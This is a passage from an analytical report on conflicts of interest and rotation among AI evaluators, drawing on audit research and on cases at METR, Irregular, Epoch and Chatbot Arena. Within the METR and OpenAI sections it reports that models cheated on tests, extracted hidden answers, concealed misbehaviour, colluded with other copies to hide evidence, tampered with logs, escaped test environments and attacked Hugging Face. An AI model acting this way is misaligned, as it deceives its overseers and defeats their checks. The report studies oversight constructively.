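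Some of this difference could be innocent, because companies may choose to pay for trials of products that already look promising. But the company-sponsored studies generally scored no worse on standard checks of their methods, so these checks may miss the problem. A sponsor can get a good result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, or by leaving an unfavourable trial unpublished. AI developers have similar opportunities when they decide which tests an evaluator will run and which results go into the system card.

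### When disclosure backfires

If conflicts of interest are hard to remove, evaluators can at least disclose them, as the AI Evaluator Forum's standard requires. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) provides the best-known evidence that disclosure can make matters worse. In its experiment, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the person they advised guessed too high.

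Advisers with this conflict inflated their advice, and they inflated it further when the other person knew about the conflict. People who knew about it discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain and his colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate more to make up for the discount they expect, and that they may feel freer to mislead someone who has had fair warning.

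The advisers were strangers with no reputation to protect, so the result may not apply to an organisation that publishes reports under its own name for years. In his dissertation, Cain also examined which organisational settings might reduce or worsen the shortcomings of disclosure. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, later found that advisers who could refuse a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it.

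Disclosure may therefore do more to change evaluators' behaviour beforehand than to help readers afterwards. Evaluators who must report job talks with a developer might delay those talks until the assessment is over, but they can't delay their need for access.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

AI evaluators have few possible clients, so they probably have more to lose from offending one developer than a Gujarat audit firm had from offending one factory. Duflo and colleagues note that concern for reputation can encourage honest work in a market with a few large audit firms, but they doubt this is enough without oversight.

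The problem of vague standards also applies to AI safety assessments. The court experts were more biased on the scale that needed more judgment, and Moore's auditors worked on problems that the accounting rules didn't settle. As in Nord's disability case, influence seems more likely to affect how an evaluator interprets a finding than the finding itself.

Errors in AI evaluations, like those in Gujarat's audits, can also stay hidden for a long time. The regulator in Gujarat already suspected that audits were unreliable, but learned how unreliable only through back-checks.

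A pooled fund for AI evaluation is unlikely to reduce false findings by 80%, the size of the effect in Gujarat. Many auditors there seem to have invented their readings, and nothing suggests that AI evaluators do the same. The organisations that test leading models generally run the tests they describe, so there is less misconduct for better terms to correct.

Paying evaluators for accuracy would be difficult in AI safety assessments, because it requires a correct answer to compare theirs with. Back-checks could provide one for some tests. A developer can save an exact copy of a model for the second evaluator to test, whereas a factory's pollution may change between visits. But the question of whether a developer's safeguards are good enough has no correct answer to check against. Paying evaluators to agree with a second opinion on that question might only lead them to guess what the second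 evaluator will say.

Randomly assigning an evaluator to each new model could also waste time if evaluators need weeks to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when getting to know a client is expensive.

Finally, studies of fees can't show how much bias comes from the fear of losing access, which is the main pressure on evaluators such as METR that take no payment. Plants in Gujarat risked closure if they failed to submit an audit, and the regulator could cut off their electricity if they polluted too much. When audit reports became more truthful, the dirtiest plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to read them. By contrast, most AI developers can still turn an evaluator away, and no regulator routinely acts on what evaluators find.

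## Developer influence in the record of AI evaluations

Nobody has run a trial like Gujarat's on AI evaluators. The available evidence is a small public record of the reports evaluators have published, the terms they worked under, and a few disputes over money and selective results. This record can show how much power a developer had over a report and whether the evaluator published something unwelcome anyway, but not what the same evaluator would have written if it had nothing to lose by displeasing the developer.

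### METR's reports on new models

METR has the longest series of published reports. Between August 2025 and September 2026 it published four evaluations of particular models in partnership with their developers.

| Model and date of report | Access | Time | Payment | Developer's right over the text | Unfavourable finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Model before release, reasoning traces, answers to a checklist | From four weeks before release | None | OpenAI had to review and approve it | Main conclusion reassuring |
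| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | Two versions of the model, reasoning traces, answers to a checklist | Two weeks | None | OpenAI had to review and approve it | Model cheated in 14 of 385 test runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June 2026 | Final version and a "railfree" one, reasoning traces, answers to a questionnaire | Not stated | None | OpenAI had to review and approve it | Highest cheating rate METR had detected in a public model; concealment of misbehaviour |
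| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | Before release | — | None | — | — |

Reasoning traces are the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The payment column is based on METR's general statement, in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, that it accepts no compensation for this work. Dashes mark points that METR's one-line index entry for the Opus 5.5 evaluation doesn't cover.

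In August 2025, METR noted that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the GPT-5 report, and that no other report on METR's website had required this approval. The next two reports on OpenAI models also required it.

METR describes an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material and leave conclusions about risk alone. METR says it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of the review. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed what was removed from the GPT-5 report: details of the checklist, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and context about an interim report. None of this looks like an attempt to hide bad news. But in both later reports, METR told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on nonpublic information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

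METR's terms with developers have not improved steadily. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, did not need approval from the four companies in it, but five weeks later the GPT-5.6 Sol report again needed OpenAI's approval. METR had secured the better terms for one project but not for its other work with OpenAI.

The time METR gets to test models before release has also varied. It received GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025, and GPT-5 four weeks before release. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access to GPT-5 had made the evaluation more meaningful than those of past models. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the period fell to about two weeks, and METR's published diary shows how little of that was usable. METR received one version of the model on 4 November and another on 7 November,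 which OpenAI confirmed as final on 11 November. A day later OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its tests again. That left METR two days before it sent OpenAI a preliminary draft on 14 November, and a week before publication. Nothing suggests that OpenAI planned this, but a hurried evaluator is more likely to miss a problem, whatever the cause.

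The same report relied on OpenAI's statements for much of its argument. For example, METR asked whether training had given the model a reason to hide its reasoning and whether OpenAI relied on the model for critical safety work, and OpenAI answered no to both. METR published a table summarizing the answers, said it had not verified them, and assumed they were true. The table, which an evaluator trying to please OpenAI could have left out, lets readers see which parts of the low-risk conclusion depend on those answers.

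### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

The GPT-5.6 Sol report shows how much can depend on an evaluator's judgment even in a test with a numerical score. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR gives the model a set of software tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, records which ones it completes, and fits a curve to the results:

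chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids instead of solving the problem. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) had to decide how to count such runs, and published the result for each way of counting them.

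| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | — |

An invented example shows why the figures differ so much. Suppose a model attempts five day-long tasks, solves one honestly, cheats on three and fails one. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards the three runs, which leaves only two tasks. The long tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. If the model seems to succeed at nearly all of them, the curve crosses 50% far beyond the longest task in the set, so a result such as 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks, is an extrapolation.

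METR called none of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. It based this on the long-run trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR relied more heavily on evidence from the model's developer after its own test failed to produce a usable result.

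It isn't obvious which figure OpenAI would have preferred, because a long horizon would impress customers and a short one would make the model look less dangerous. METR published all three figures and began with the problem, as an honest evaluator would. Transformer reported the failure in its headline, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

METR's interpretation of the cheating is easier to criticise. METR reported that Sol had concealed misbehaviour, and that incidents OpenAI had shared with it included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. Because OpenAI had noticed these incidents and passed them on, METR called them a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch worse behaviour. It also said it might worry more if future models misbehaved less, because they might have learned to escape detection.

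Less than two weeks after that report came out, OpenAI's agents began the activity that led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR's argument is still reasonable, because a company that hides its incidents is more worrying than one that reports them. METR had also said in the same report that a test before release could not establish whether OpenAI's monitoring worked. A sceptic could say that METR interpreted an unflattering fact favourably because it wanted to be invited back, but an evaluator with no ties to OpenAI could have made the same argument and been just as unlucky with the timing.

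The ambiguity over cheating also makes it harder to check whether METR's earlier work was too lenient by comparing its forecasts with later results, which would otherwise be a good test. In November 2025, METR projected that OpenAI's models would have a time horizon of at most about 13 hours by April 2026, and it considered 20 hours a safe upper limit for the next six months. A time horizon of 11.3 hours for Sol, which arrived in June, would fit that projection, whereas 71 hours would suggest that METR had been far too lenient.

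### What METR says it left out

The most direct evidence of developers' influence comes from METR's own note to its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote that its dependence on good working relationships with companies affected the project's design and decisions along the way. It let any company withdraw without public disclosure at any point before approving the use of its information. It set "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons of the companies' safety or capabilities. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

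The last of these sounds like ordinary good editing, since a report shouldn't contain claims its writers can't defend. But it is unclear whether METR was as quick to cut weak claims that flattered a company, because its note mentions only unflattering ones. If METR examined unflattering claims more closely than the rest, the report would favor the companies even if every cut was justified.

Readers lose more from the lack of comparisons between companies. METR had private information from all four companies on the same questions over the same month, and no outsider was in a better position to say whose monitoring was weakest, which a regulator or large customer would want to know. But participation was voluntary, and a company that expected to come last would have had a good reason to stay away. METR probably had to choose between reporting on four companies without ranking them and ranking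 fewer companies.

The companies also removed material that METR found interesting, and METR mentioned only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It warned readers about redactions in its November 2026 report on Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

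METR stands by its conclusions, and its willingness to publish all this counts in its favour. It also does not appear to have lost access because of its candour. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, but Anthropic still had METR evaluate Opus 5.5 that September. OpenAI brought METR in after the critical findings on Sol, and signed a new agreement with it in November after the report on the Hugging Face attack.

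However, three cases are too few to show that harsh reports are safe for evaluators. If each report carried a 30% chance of exclusion, the illustrative figure used earlier, METR would still have had about a one-in-three chance of avoiding exclusion after all three. Developers may also find it easier to drop less well-known evaluators.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack tested independence under worse conditions. OpenAI was the subject of the inquiry, held the records and chose the investigators. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice because their initial data was too limited.

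Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes the result as the work of two independent organisations, METR and Redwood. However, Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, took part under a contract with METR, and the investigation's three members wrote one report. The report therefore counts as a single opinion rather than two that agree.

OpenAI didn't pay the investigators, but it limited what they could examine. Greenblatt (2026) notes that OpenAI defined the incident period as 7 to 13 July, although the dates in the report's scope start on 26 June. Investigators who can examine only what the company chooses may describe that part accurately and still miss where the problem began. Six days is also very little time for three people to understand more than 70,000 messages between agents.

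The evaluators still published serious findings. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unauthorised message board, worked together for days to trick the software scoring their test, and tried to tamper with logs. According to the report, OpenAI made no redactions important to the report's conclusions other than those marked in the text. OpenAI published its own technical report in the same week, so readers could compare the two accounts.

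This is good evidence that an evaluator chosen by the developer can publish damaging details. It is weaker evidence about failures that nobody outside the company has heard of. The attack was already public, Hugging Face had released its own technical timeline, and OpenAI would have gained little by suppressing facts that its victim could supply. No comparable published case shows what happens when an investigator finds a failure that is still unknown outside the company.

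A month before the report appeared, METR also published a set of questions that a thorough outside investigation of such incidents should answer, along with the access it might need. This gave readers a standard for judging the work. Stating the requirements in advance makes it harder for an evaluator to pretend later that a limited investigation was enough.

### Irregular's failed tests

The escapes from Irregular's test environment in the summer of 2026 were failures to contain models. They don't show that Irregular softened its findings for the customers who paid for the tests. The escapes embarrassed those customers, who then had to disclose them, and a firm trying to please its customers would have wanted to avoid that.

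The failures show a problem of competence, which taking no fees doesn't protect against. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI lost control of its agents in a test environment, and the agents then attacked Hugging Face. These incidents are not equally serious, and METR's involved human attackers rather than escaping models, but a rule about who pays evaluators would have prevented none of them.

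Sharing a test supplier concentrates developers' risk. Suppose that each supplier has a 5% chance per year of a serious leak that affects all its customers. If four developers use different suppliers, the expected number of affected developers is 0.2 a year, and the chance that all four are affected in the same year is about one in 160,000. If they all use the same supplier, the expected number is still 0.2, but the chance that all four are affected is 5%. Buyers of ordinary software face the same problem, but it is worse here because so few firms can test a leading model's hacking abilities that a developer that wanted to leave Irregular would have trouble finding a replacement.

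Concentration affects bias too, though in which direction is unclear, because Irregular and its few big customers depend on each other.

The episode does bear on commercial incentives in one respect. Irregular declined to say whether other customers had had the same problem. Its contracts may well have forbidden it to answer, but investors would hardly welcome a longer list of failures, and an evaluator's reports on its own mistakes are findings too. METR published its two incidents even though donors might also react badly to such news, but those incidents were much less damaging.

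To find out whether Irregular favours its customers, someone would have to compare its results on their models with its results on similar models from companies that don't pay it, and then have another laboratory repeat both sets of tests.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

Two disputes from the first half of 2025 concern benchmarks, fixed sets of tests for comparing models. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Existing models solved fewer than 2% of them, but in December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%.

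Few people outside OpenAI and Epoch AI knew at first that OpenAI had paid for Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote its problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper on the day o3 was announced, and the arrangement became widely known in January 2025. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on them. He also said that Epoch should have been more open, but that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch.

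No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the answers, and its funding was a reasonable way to get an expensive benchmark made. The contract's secrecy did more harm, because readers could not discount the result when it first appeared. Disclosure does not always protect people from biased advice, as the experiment with the jar of coins showed, but people cannot adjust for a conflict of interest they don't know about.

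Epoch then disclosed who owned the problems and said it would withhold the solutions to 50 of them from OpenAI. In April 2025 it ran its own test of the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, far below OpenAI's figure. The two tests differed in the version of the model, the set of problems and probably the computing power, so the gap doesn't prove that either score was wrong. But Epoch had taken OpenAI's money and still published a score that made OpenAI's announcement look worse. Epoch was under close scrutiny by then, which probably made the score easier to publish.

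### Private tests and public rankings

The second dispute was about choosing which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking, people voted for the better of two anonymous models' answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that some developers could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

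Testing several versions and reporting only the best result raises a developer's score even if every vote is honest and all the versions are equally good. Suppose each version's measured score varies by chance around its true value with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, a developer that tests one version will get that version's true score, while one that reports the best of 27 equally good versions will get a score about 20 points too high. A developer that tests only once, or doesn't know it may test more often, will look worse by comparison than it is.

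Chatbot Arena's operators replied that they had publicly described their policy on pre-release testing and that any developer could use such testing. This answers the charge of favouritism better than the charge that the published scores were too high. Even if the testing is open to everyone, it gives the most help to companies that can afford to make dozens of versions.

The operators tightened their rules after Meta's highly ranked entry turned out to be a version tuned for conversation rather than the model Meta had released. Later in 2025 they became a company, raised $100 million and began to sell evaluations to developers. They now have a conflict of interest from paying customers, in addition to the ranking's problem of selection.

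Selection can also distort the record of safety assessments when companies withhold whole reports. Suppose ten companies each invite an evaluator in, under terms that let them withdraw silently. Two of the assessments turn out badly, and one of those two companies withdraws. The public sees nine reports, one of them bad. Even if all nine are honest, the public concludes that 11% of companies have a serious problem when the true figure is 20%.

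### Reports nobody sees

The main limit of the record is that it may omit evaluations that developers left or cancelled. METR's pilot lists four participants, but under its terms a fifth company could have taken part and left without anyone outside knowing. METR's policy is also to share the names of developers whose unreleased models it is testing, and the dates of those tests, only with the researchers directly involved (METR, 2026). This protects developers' launch plans, but it also means that an evaluation a developer cancelled after a bad early result would leave no public trace.

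Some outside tests are known publicly only through the developer's account. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that METR's testing was consistent with Anthropic's own conclusion about automated AI research. METR's list of evaluation reports has no entry for either model. METR may have agreed entirely, or it may have had reservations that Anthropic's one-sentence summary left out.

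METR lists no report on OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI may have refused access, METR may have had no staff to spare, or METR may have done some work and not published it. These explanations would have different implications for independence, but outsiders can't tell which is correct. A public register of access requests, with the developer's answer and the reason for any refusal, would let them tell.

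Nobody appears to have published the most useful comparison, a study of paid and unpaid evaluators testing the same AI model. The closest existing case is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which both METR, which took no fee, and Irregular, which has OpenAI as a customer, tested. METR found a small improvement over GPT-5. In the results OpenAI published, Irregular found that the model's hacking abilities were similar to GPT-5's and that it solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the two evaluators measured different things, both depended on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI controlled how Irregular's results appeared.

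A proper study would give both kinds of evaluator the same snapshot, the same tests and the same number of days, and compare their conclusions. It would need about 450 separate judgments from each kind of evaluator to reliably detect a gap like the one between the two groups of auditors in Moore's experiment. Having every evaluator judge the same cases would reduce that number, but evaluators are scarce, and most have never been allowed to test an unreleased model.

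## Does rotating evaluators help?

METR published nine reports on OpenAI models in three and a half years. A financial auditor who reports once a year would take nine years to produce as many. Many countries require auditor rotation, which means replacing the auditor, or the person leading the audit, after a set time. Researchers have studied these rules for decades and still disagree about whether they improve audits.

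Supporters of rotation expect a new auditor to find more problems, because someone new has no earlier approval to defend. They also expect the outgoing auditor to take more care, knowing that a successor will soon look at the same accounts. Opponents expect a new auditor to find fewer problems, because someone new doesn't yet know where this client's problems tend to be. All of these effects could occur in the same handover, so whether rotation helps depends on whether the gains outweigh the loss.

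### What a rule can rotate

A rotation rule can require a new evaluating organisation, a new team leader, or a new site inspector. Replacing the team leader or inspector breaks up friendships and habits of thought, but their employer still wants the next contract or the next model to assess. Replacing the organisation also reduces this pressure to please the developer.

The evaluator in the earlier calculation made $0.5 million a year from one developer and valued money 10% less for each year it had to wait. With n more years of work ahead, the value of that work in millions of dollars is

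V = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

With no limit on tenure, V is $4.5 million, and the evaluator needs $27 million of other business at stake for honesty to pay. In the first year of a five-year appointment, with four more years remaining, V is about $1.5 million, and roughly $9 million of other business is enough. In the last year, V is zero. Limiting tenure works only if the developer can't offer the evaluator anything else, such as a contract for monitoring software or a later reappointment.

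### The limits now in force

| Rule | Who must rotate | Longest tenure | Break before returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the rules under it | Lead audit partner and reviewing partner | 5 years | 5 years |
| EU audit regulation of 2014 | Audit firm | 10 years; a country may allow 20 after a public tender, or 24 with joint auditors | 4 years |
| EU audit regulation of 2014 | Partners responsible for the audit | 7 years | 3 years |
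| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Organisation that audits a very large online platform or search engine | 10 years | None stated |

American regulators considered making audit firms rotate too, but dropped the idea in 2014 after hundreds of comment letters from company directors. The directors worried that rotation would bring in inexperienced auditors, especially in specialised industries. That worry carries some weight for AI, where few people can do safety assessments, though the directors may simply have wanted to keep the auditors they had.

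The Digital Services Act is the closest of these laws to AI evaluation, since it requires yearly audits of how large technology companies manage risks to the public. No auditor can reach its ten-year limit before 2033, because the limit counts only audits done under the Act, whose duties first applied to the largest platforms in 2023.

No standard, agreement or statute on evaluating advanced AI models appears to require rotation. The independence rules described earlier, in the Illinois and California laws, AEF-1 and OpenAI's four agreements, deal mainly with money, jobs and control. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists safeguards worth borrowing from other fields, including registers of interests, cooling-off periods and limits on selling other services, but not rotation. Charnock and colleagues discuss how long an embedded assessment should last, and prefer one that runs continuously.

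### Changing the lead partner

The best evidence that new evaluators help comes from auditing in China. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang used data on audit adjustments, the corrections an auditor makes a company apply to its draft accounts. Most researchers see only the final accounts and have to infer what the auditor did. Adjustments were more frequent in the outgoing partner's last year and the incoming partner's first.

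Worse drafts probably don't explain the additional adjustments, because the law fixed the dates of these handovers and companies had no obvious reason to write worse drafts in just those two years. Fresh eyes can't explain the rise in the outgoing partner's last year, since she already knew the company. She probably didn't want her successor to find something she had let through.

A similar rule in the United States seems to do very little. Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied it in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, using confidential data from the PCAOB, which inspects American auditors. According to CPA Practice Advisor, the data covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 compulsory changes of partner between 2008 and 2014. On average, they found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little evidence that a new partner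 improved them. After a change, audit hours rose and fees fell, then both moved back toward their earlier levels.

With a sample that large, the researchers are unlikely to have missed a big effect. However, American lead partners have to leave after five years, so the study can show that the fifth year is about as good as the first, but not how a partner would perform after 15 years with the same client. Opponents of rotation therefore can't use it to argue for having no limit.

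Gipper and colleagues also found evidence of shadowing, in which the next partner follows the audit before taking it over. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, gives shadowing, gradual handovers and pressure to standardise within a firm as reasons why a new partner may not take a fresh look. A firm that prepares the new partner thoroughly, through shadowing and a gradual handover, will lose less knowledge, but it will probably also pass on some of the old conclusions.

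The effect of rotation seems to depend heavily on the setting. *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) covers 273 listed Chinese companies from 2004 to 2011 and reports better audits in the three years after a compulsory change of partner. The improvement was greatest in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms. There was no improvement where legal institutions were more developed or a few large firms dominated. The American result fits this pattern, since the United States has developed legal institutions and a few dominant audit firms.

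AI evaluation fits this pattern less neatly. A few organisations dominate the field, which suggests that rotation would achieve little, but their work is subject to little law or inspection, which suggests that rotation would help. These organisations are also far smaller than the big audit firms, and may lack the internal reviewers that could make a change of partner unnecessary at those firms.

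Rotation also helps less if the same person soon returns. In China, audit partners can return to a client after two years away. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* reports that those who did return tended to treat their old clients more favourably, judging by the formal reservations in their audit opinions. Companies may mainly invite back partners who were already lenient, but either way, a short break lets a friendly relationship resume.

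### Changing the whole firm

Italy has required companies to rotate audit firms since 1975. Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that in their final year, outgoing firms kept up their effort but charged 7% more than normal. Incoming firms charged 16% less than normal in their first year and worked 17% more hours, so they earned about 28% less per hour. They later more than made up for the discount, which is close to the low-balling in DeAngelo's model.

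The quality of companies' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change of auditor than in later years. Cameran and colleagues concluded that the Italian evidence doesn't support compulsory rotation, because rotation costs money and the accounts improve the longer an auditor stays.

Reappointment incentives could also explain this pattern. Italian auditors served three-year terms, renewable twice. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, pointed out that auditors had an incentive to seek reappointment during the first two terms but not the third. They therefore expected the best audits in the third term, and found them there, according to Bocconi University's *Mandatory audit firm rotation*. They measured quality by how cautious the accounts were, though cautious accounts aren't always accurate.

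If the later years were better because the auditor had learned the business, rotation loses that knowledge. If they were better because the auditor no longer worried about renewal, the limit on tenure produced the improvement, and the mistake was to allow renewals. Both explanations predict weak early years and good late ones, so these results don't show which is correct. For AI evaluators, the second explanation would favour a single fixed term without renewal, because the evaluator would then be in the same position from the first day as an Italian auditor in their last term.

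Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors' tenure did not stop them from filing false readings, which is a reason not to expect too much from such limits. An auditor who had to leave one plant could still gain from being known as lenient, because other plants were choosing auditors too.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from which clients stay. Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey explain in *Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality* that auditors tend to drop clients with aggressive accounts, and that these clients tend to move from auditor to auditor. Suppose an auditor takes on 100 clients, of whom 20 are aggressive, and half of the remaining aggressive clients leave each year. After three years, two or three aggressive clients remain among about 82, so their share has fallen from 20% to about 3%. The long-standing clients have much cleaner accounts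 on average, even though the auditor has not improved.

Mandatory rotation on a fixed date avoids much of this problem, though not all of it in Italy, where a company could replace its auditor after three or six years.

Bowlin and colleagues therefore ran a laboratory experiment in which pairs of people played a game over a computer network, one as manager and the other as auditor. The manager chose aggressive or conservative reporting and could make true or false claims about that choice. The auditor chose a cheap check or an expensive one. If the auditor always chooses the cheap check, the manager does best by reporting aggressively. The auditor should then switch to the expensive check, which makes conservative reporting best for the manager, and then the cheap check is best again. No pair of choices is stable, so the auditor has to keep judging whether to believe the manager.

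The effect of rotation depended on the question the auditor was trying to answer. Auditors who assessed how likely the manager's claim was to be true became too trusting when they stayed with the same manager, and rotation helped. Among auditors who assessed how likely the claim was to be false, the rotating ones were too trusting. Bowlin and colleagues think a long relationship makes people more confident in finding support for whichever possibility they are considering. They suggest getting auditors to look for what could be false may be cheaper than rotating them.

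The experimental game leaves out most of what happens in an audit. Accounting Today's *Study questions impact of audit firm rotation on auditor skepticism* reports that the players were students who didn't know they were playing auditors. They were also anonymous, so they had little chance to become friends, and they had no complicated business to learn.

The same two questions arise in AI evaluation. OpenAI wants assessors to examine its "safety claims". An assessor can ask whether the evidence supports such a claim, or can try to prove it false, as METR did when it attacked Anthropic's monitoring. If the experiment's findings apply to AI evaluation, long tenure is a danger mainly when assessors ask whether the evidence supports a claim, and may even help when they try to disprove it.

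### Inspectors who return to the same site

Research on factory inspectors may be more relevant to evaluators working inside an AI company than research on audit partners. Audit partners work within a large firm, while inspectors rely more on personal judgment and deal with the same managers face to face.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the same factory before. Repairs since the last visit would not explain this, because a new auditor would have found fewer violations too. Less experienced and less trained audit teams also reported fewer violations. The study therefore gives some support to both predictions.

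Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, compared US government inspections of medical-device plants with later product recalls. This is a better test than counting violations, because a stricter auditor may just be fussier. They found that inspections became a poorer safeguard against recalls when the same investigator kept returning to a plant. The plants neither chose nor paid these investigators, so familiarity is a more likely explanation than money. The study is observational, so other characteristics of the plants with returning investigators may explain part of the result.

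Taken together, the case for rotating the people who work on site is stronger than the mixed results on audit partners would suggest.

### Counting assessments instead of years

Limits written for annual audits would be very loose for AI evaluators. The table shows how many assessments in a row each limit would allow.

| How often the evaluator reports | Five-year limit | Ten-year limit |
|---|---|---|
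| Once a year | 5 | 10 |
| Every quarter | 20 | 40 |
| At each release, about every two months | 30 | 60 |

An American audit partner can lead five annual audits of a company before rotating off. An evaluator who reports quarterly completes five assessments in 15 months, though it is unclear whether they are as compromised by then. Friendships probably depend on months spent together, but each report adds conclusions that an evaluator might want to defend. Tenure for AI evaluators should therefore be counted in assessments, perhaps with a limit in years as well for those who report rarely.

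A rotation rule would also have to define what counts as an assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends checking matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, reviewing training runs and releases as they happen, and monitoring the fastest-changing parts automatically. A sensible rule would count every review that ends in a published judgment and ignore the automatic monitoring. If assessments were continuous, as Charnock and colleagues prefer, the rule could count the quarterly reports.

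### The cost of starting again

Suppose an assessment takes 20 working days and a new evaluator needs ten of them to learn the developer's systems. Evaluators then spend half their time learning if they change every assessment, 10% if they change after five, and 2.5% if they change after 20. A limit of about five therefore keeps the average loss fairly small, but all of the loss falls in an evaluator's first assessment, which could be the one that covers an important new model.

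Italian auditors dealt with this by working 17% more hours in the first year. AI evaluators often can't work longer, because the developer sets the number of days. A rotation rule would need to give new evaluators extra time and schedule handovers away from major releases.

A rotation policy should also allow exceptions for incidents. Charnock and colleagues note that in the six-day investigation at OpenAI, the incident was so large that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A team that also had to learn how the company worked would have got less done.

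Short tenures have a less visible drawback. Pettinicchio (2020) warns in *Empirical evidence* that frequent rotation may give auditors less reason to invest in learning about a client. If an evaluator spent 40 days building software to search one developer's records, and the software saved five days per assessment, it would break even only after eight assessments. An evaluator who had to leave after five assessments wouldn't build it. A successor could inherit the software, but then someone other than the first evaluator would have to pay for it.

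### How many evaluators rotation needs

The number of evaluators needed to cover one developer is

N = 1 + (break ÷ tenure)

If each organisation does five quarterly assessments of a developer and then takes a break of five years (20 quarters) from it, the developer needs five organisations (N = 5). The same five could cover four developers. Each would spend five quarters at each developer in turn, then five quarters away from all four before starting again. Five is a small number compared with the few dozen organisations worldwide that evaluate AI models, but there may be only one or two that can assess a specialised subject such as biological weapons.

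The bigger problem with this schedule is that each evaluator would go straight from one developer to a competitor. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that sharing auditors can make companies worry about information leaks. A cooling-off period to protect intellectual property would keep evaluators away from the very competitors that rotation would send them to. Developers with the strictest secrecy rules would therefore find it hardest to rotate their evaluators.

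Forcing developers to change evaluators also limits evaluator shopping. In the earlier example of five evaluators who would fail between 10% and 50% of the same models, a developer that had to alternate between two would pick the two most lenient, and 15% of models would fail. If it had to rotate among three, 20% would fail. The rate would reach 30%, the same as under random assignment, only if the developer had to use all five. So if evaluators could return after a short break, the developer would keep most of the benefit of shopping.

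Supporters of rotation have a reason to prefer a wide pool of evaluators to fast turnover. *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for a large and varied pool instead of a small set of repeat auditors, partly because different organisations bring different methods. But as long as the developer picks the successor, every forced change gives it another chance to pick a lenient one.

### Changing the lead while part of the team stays

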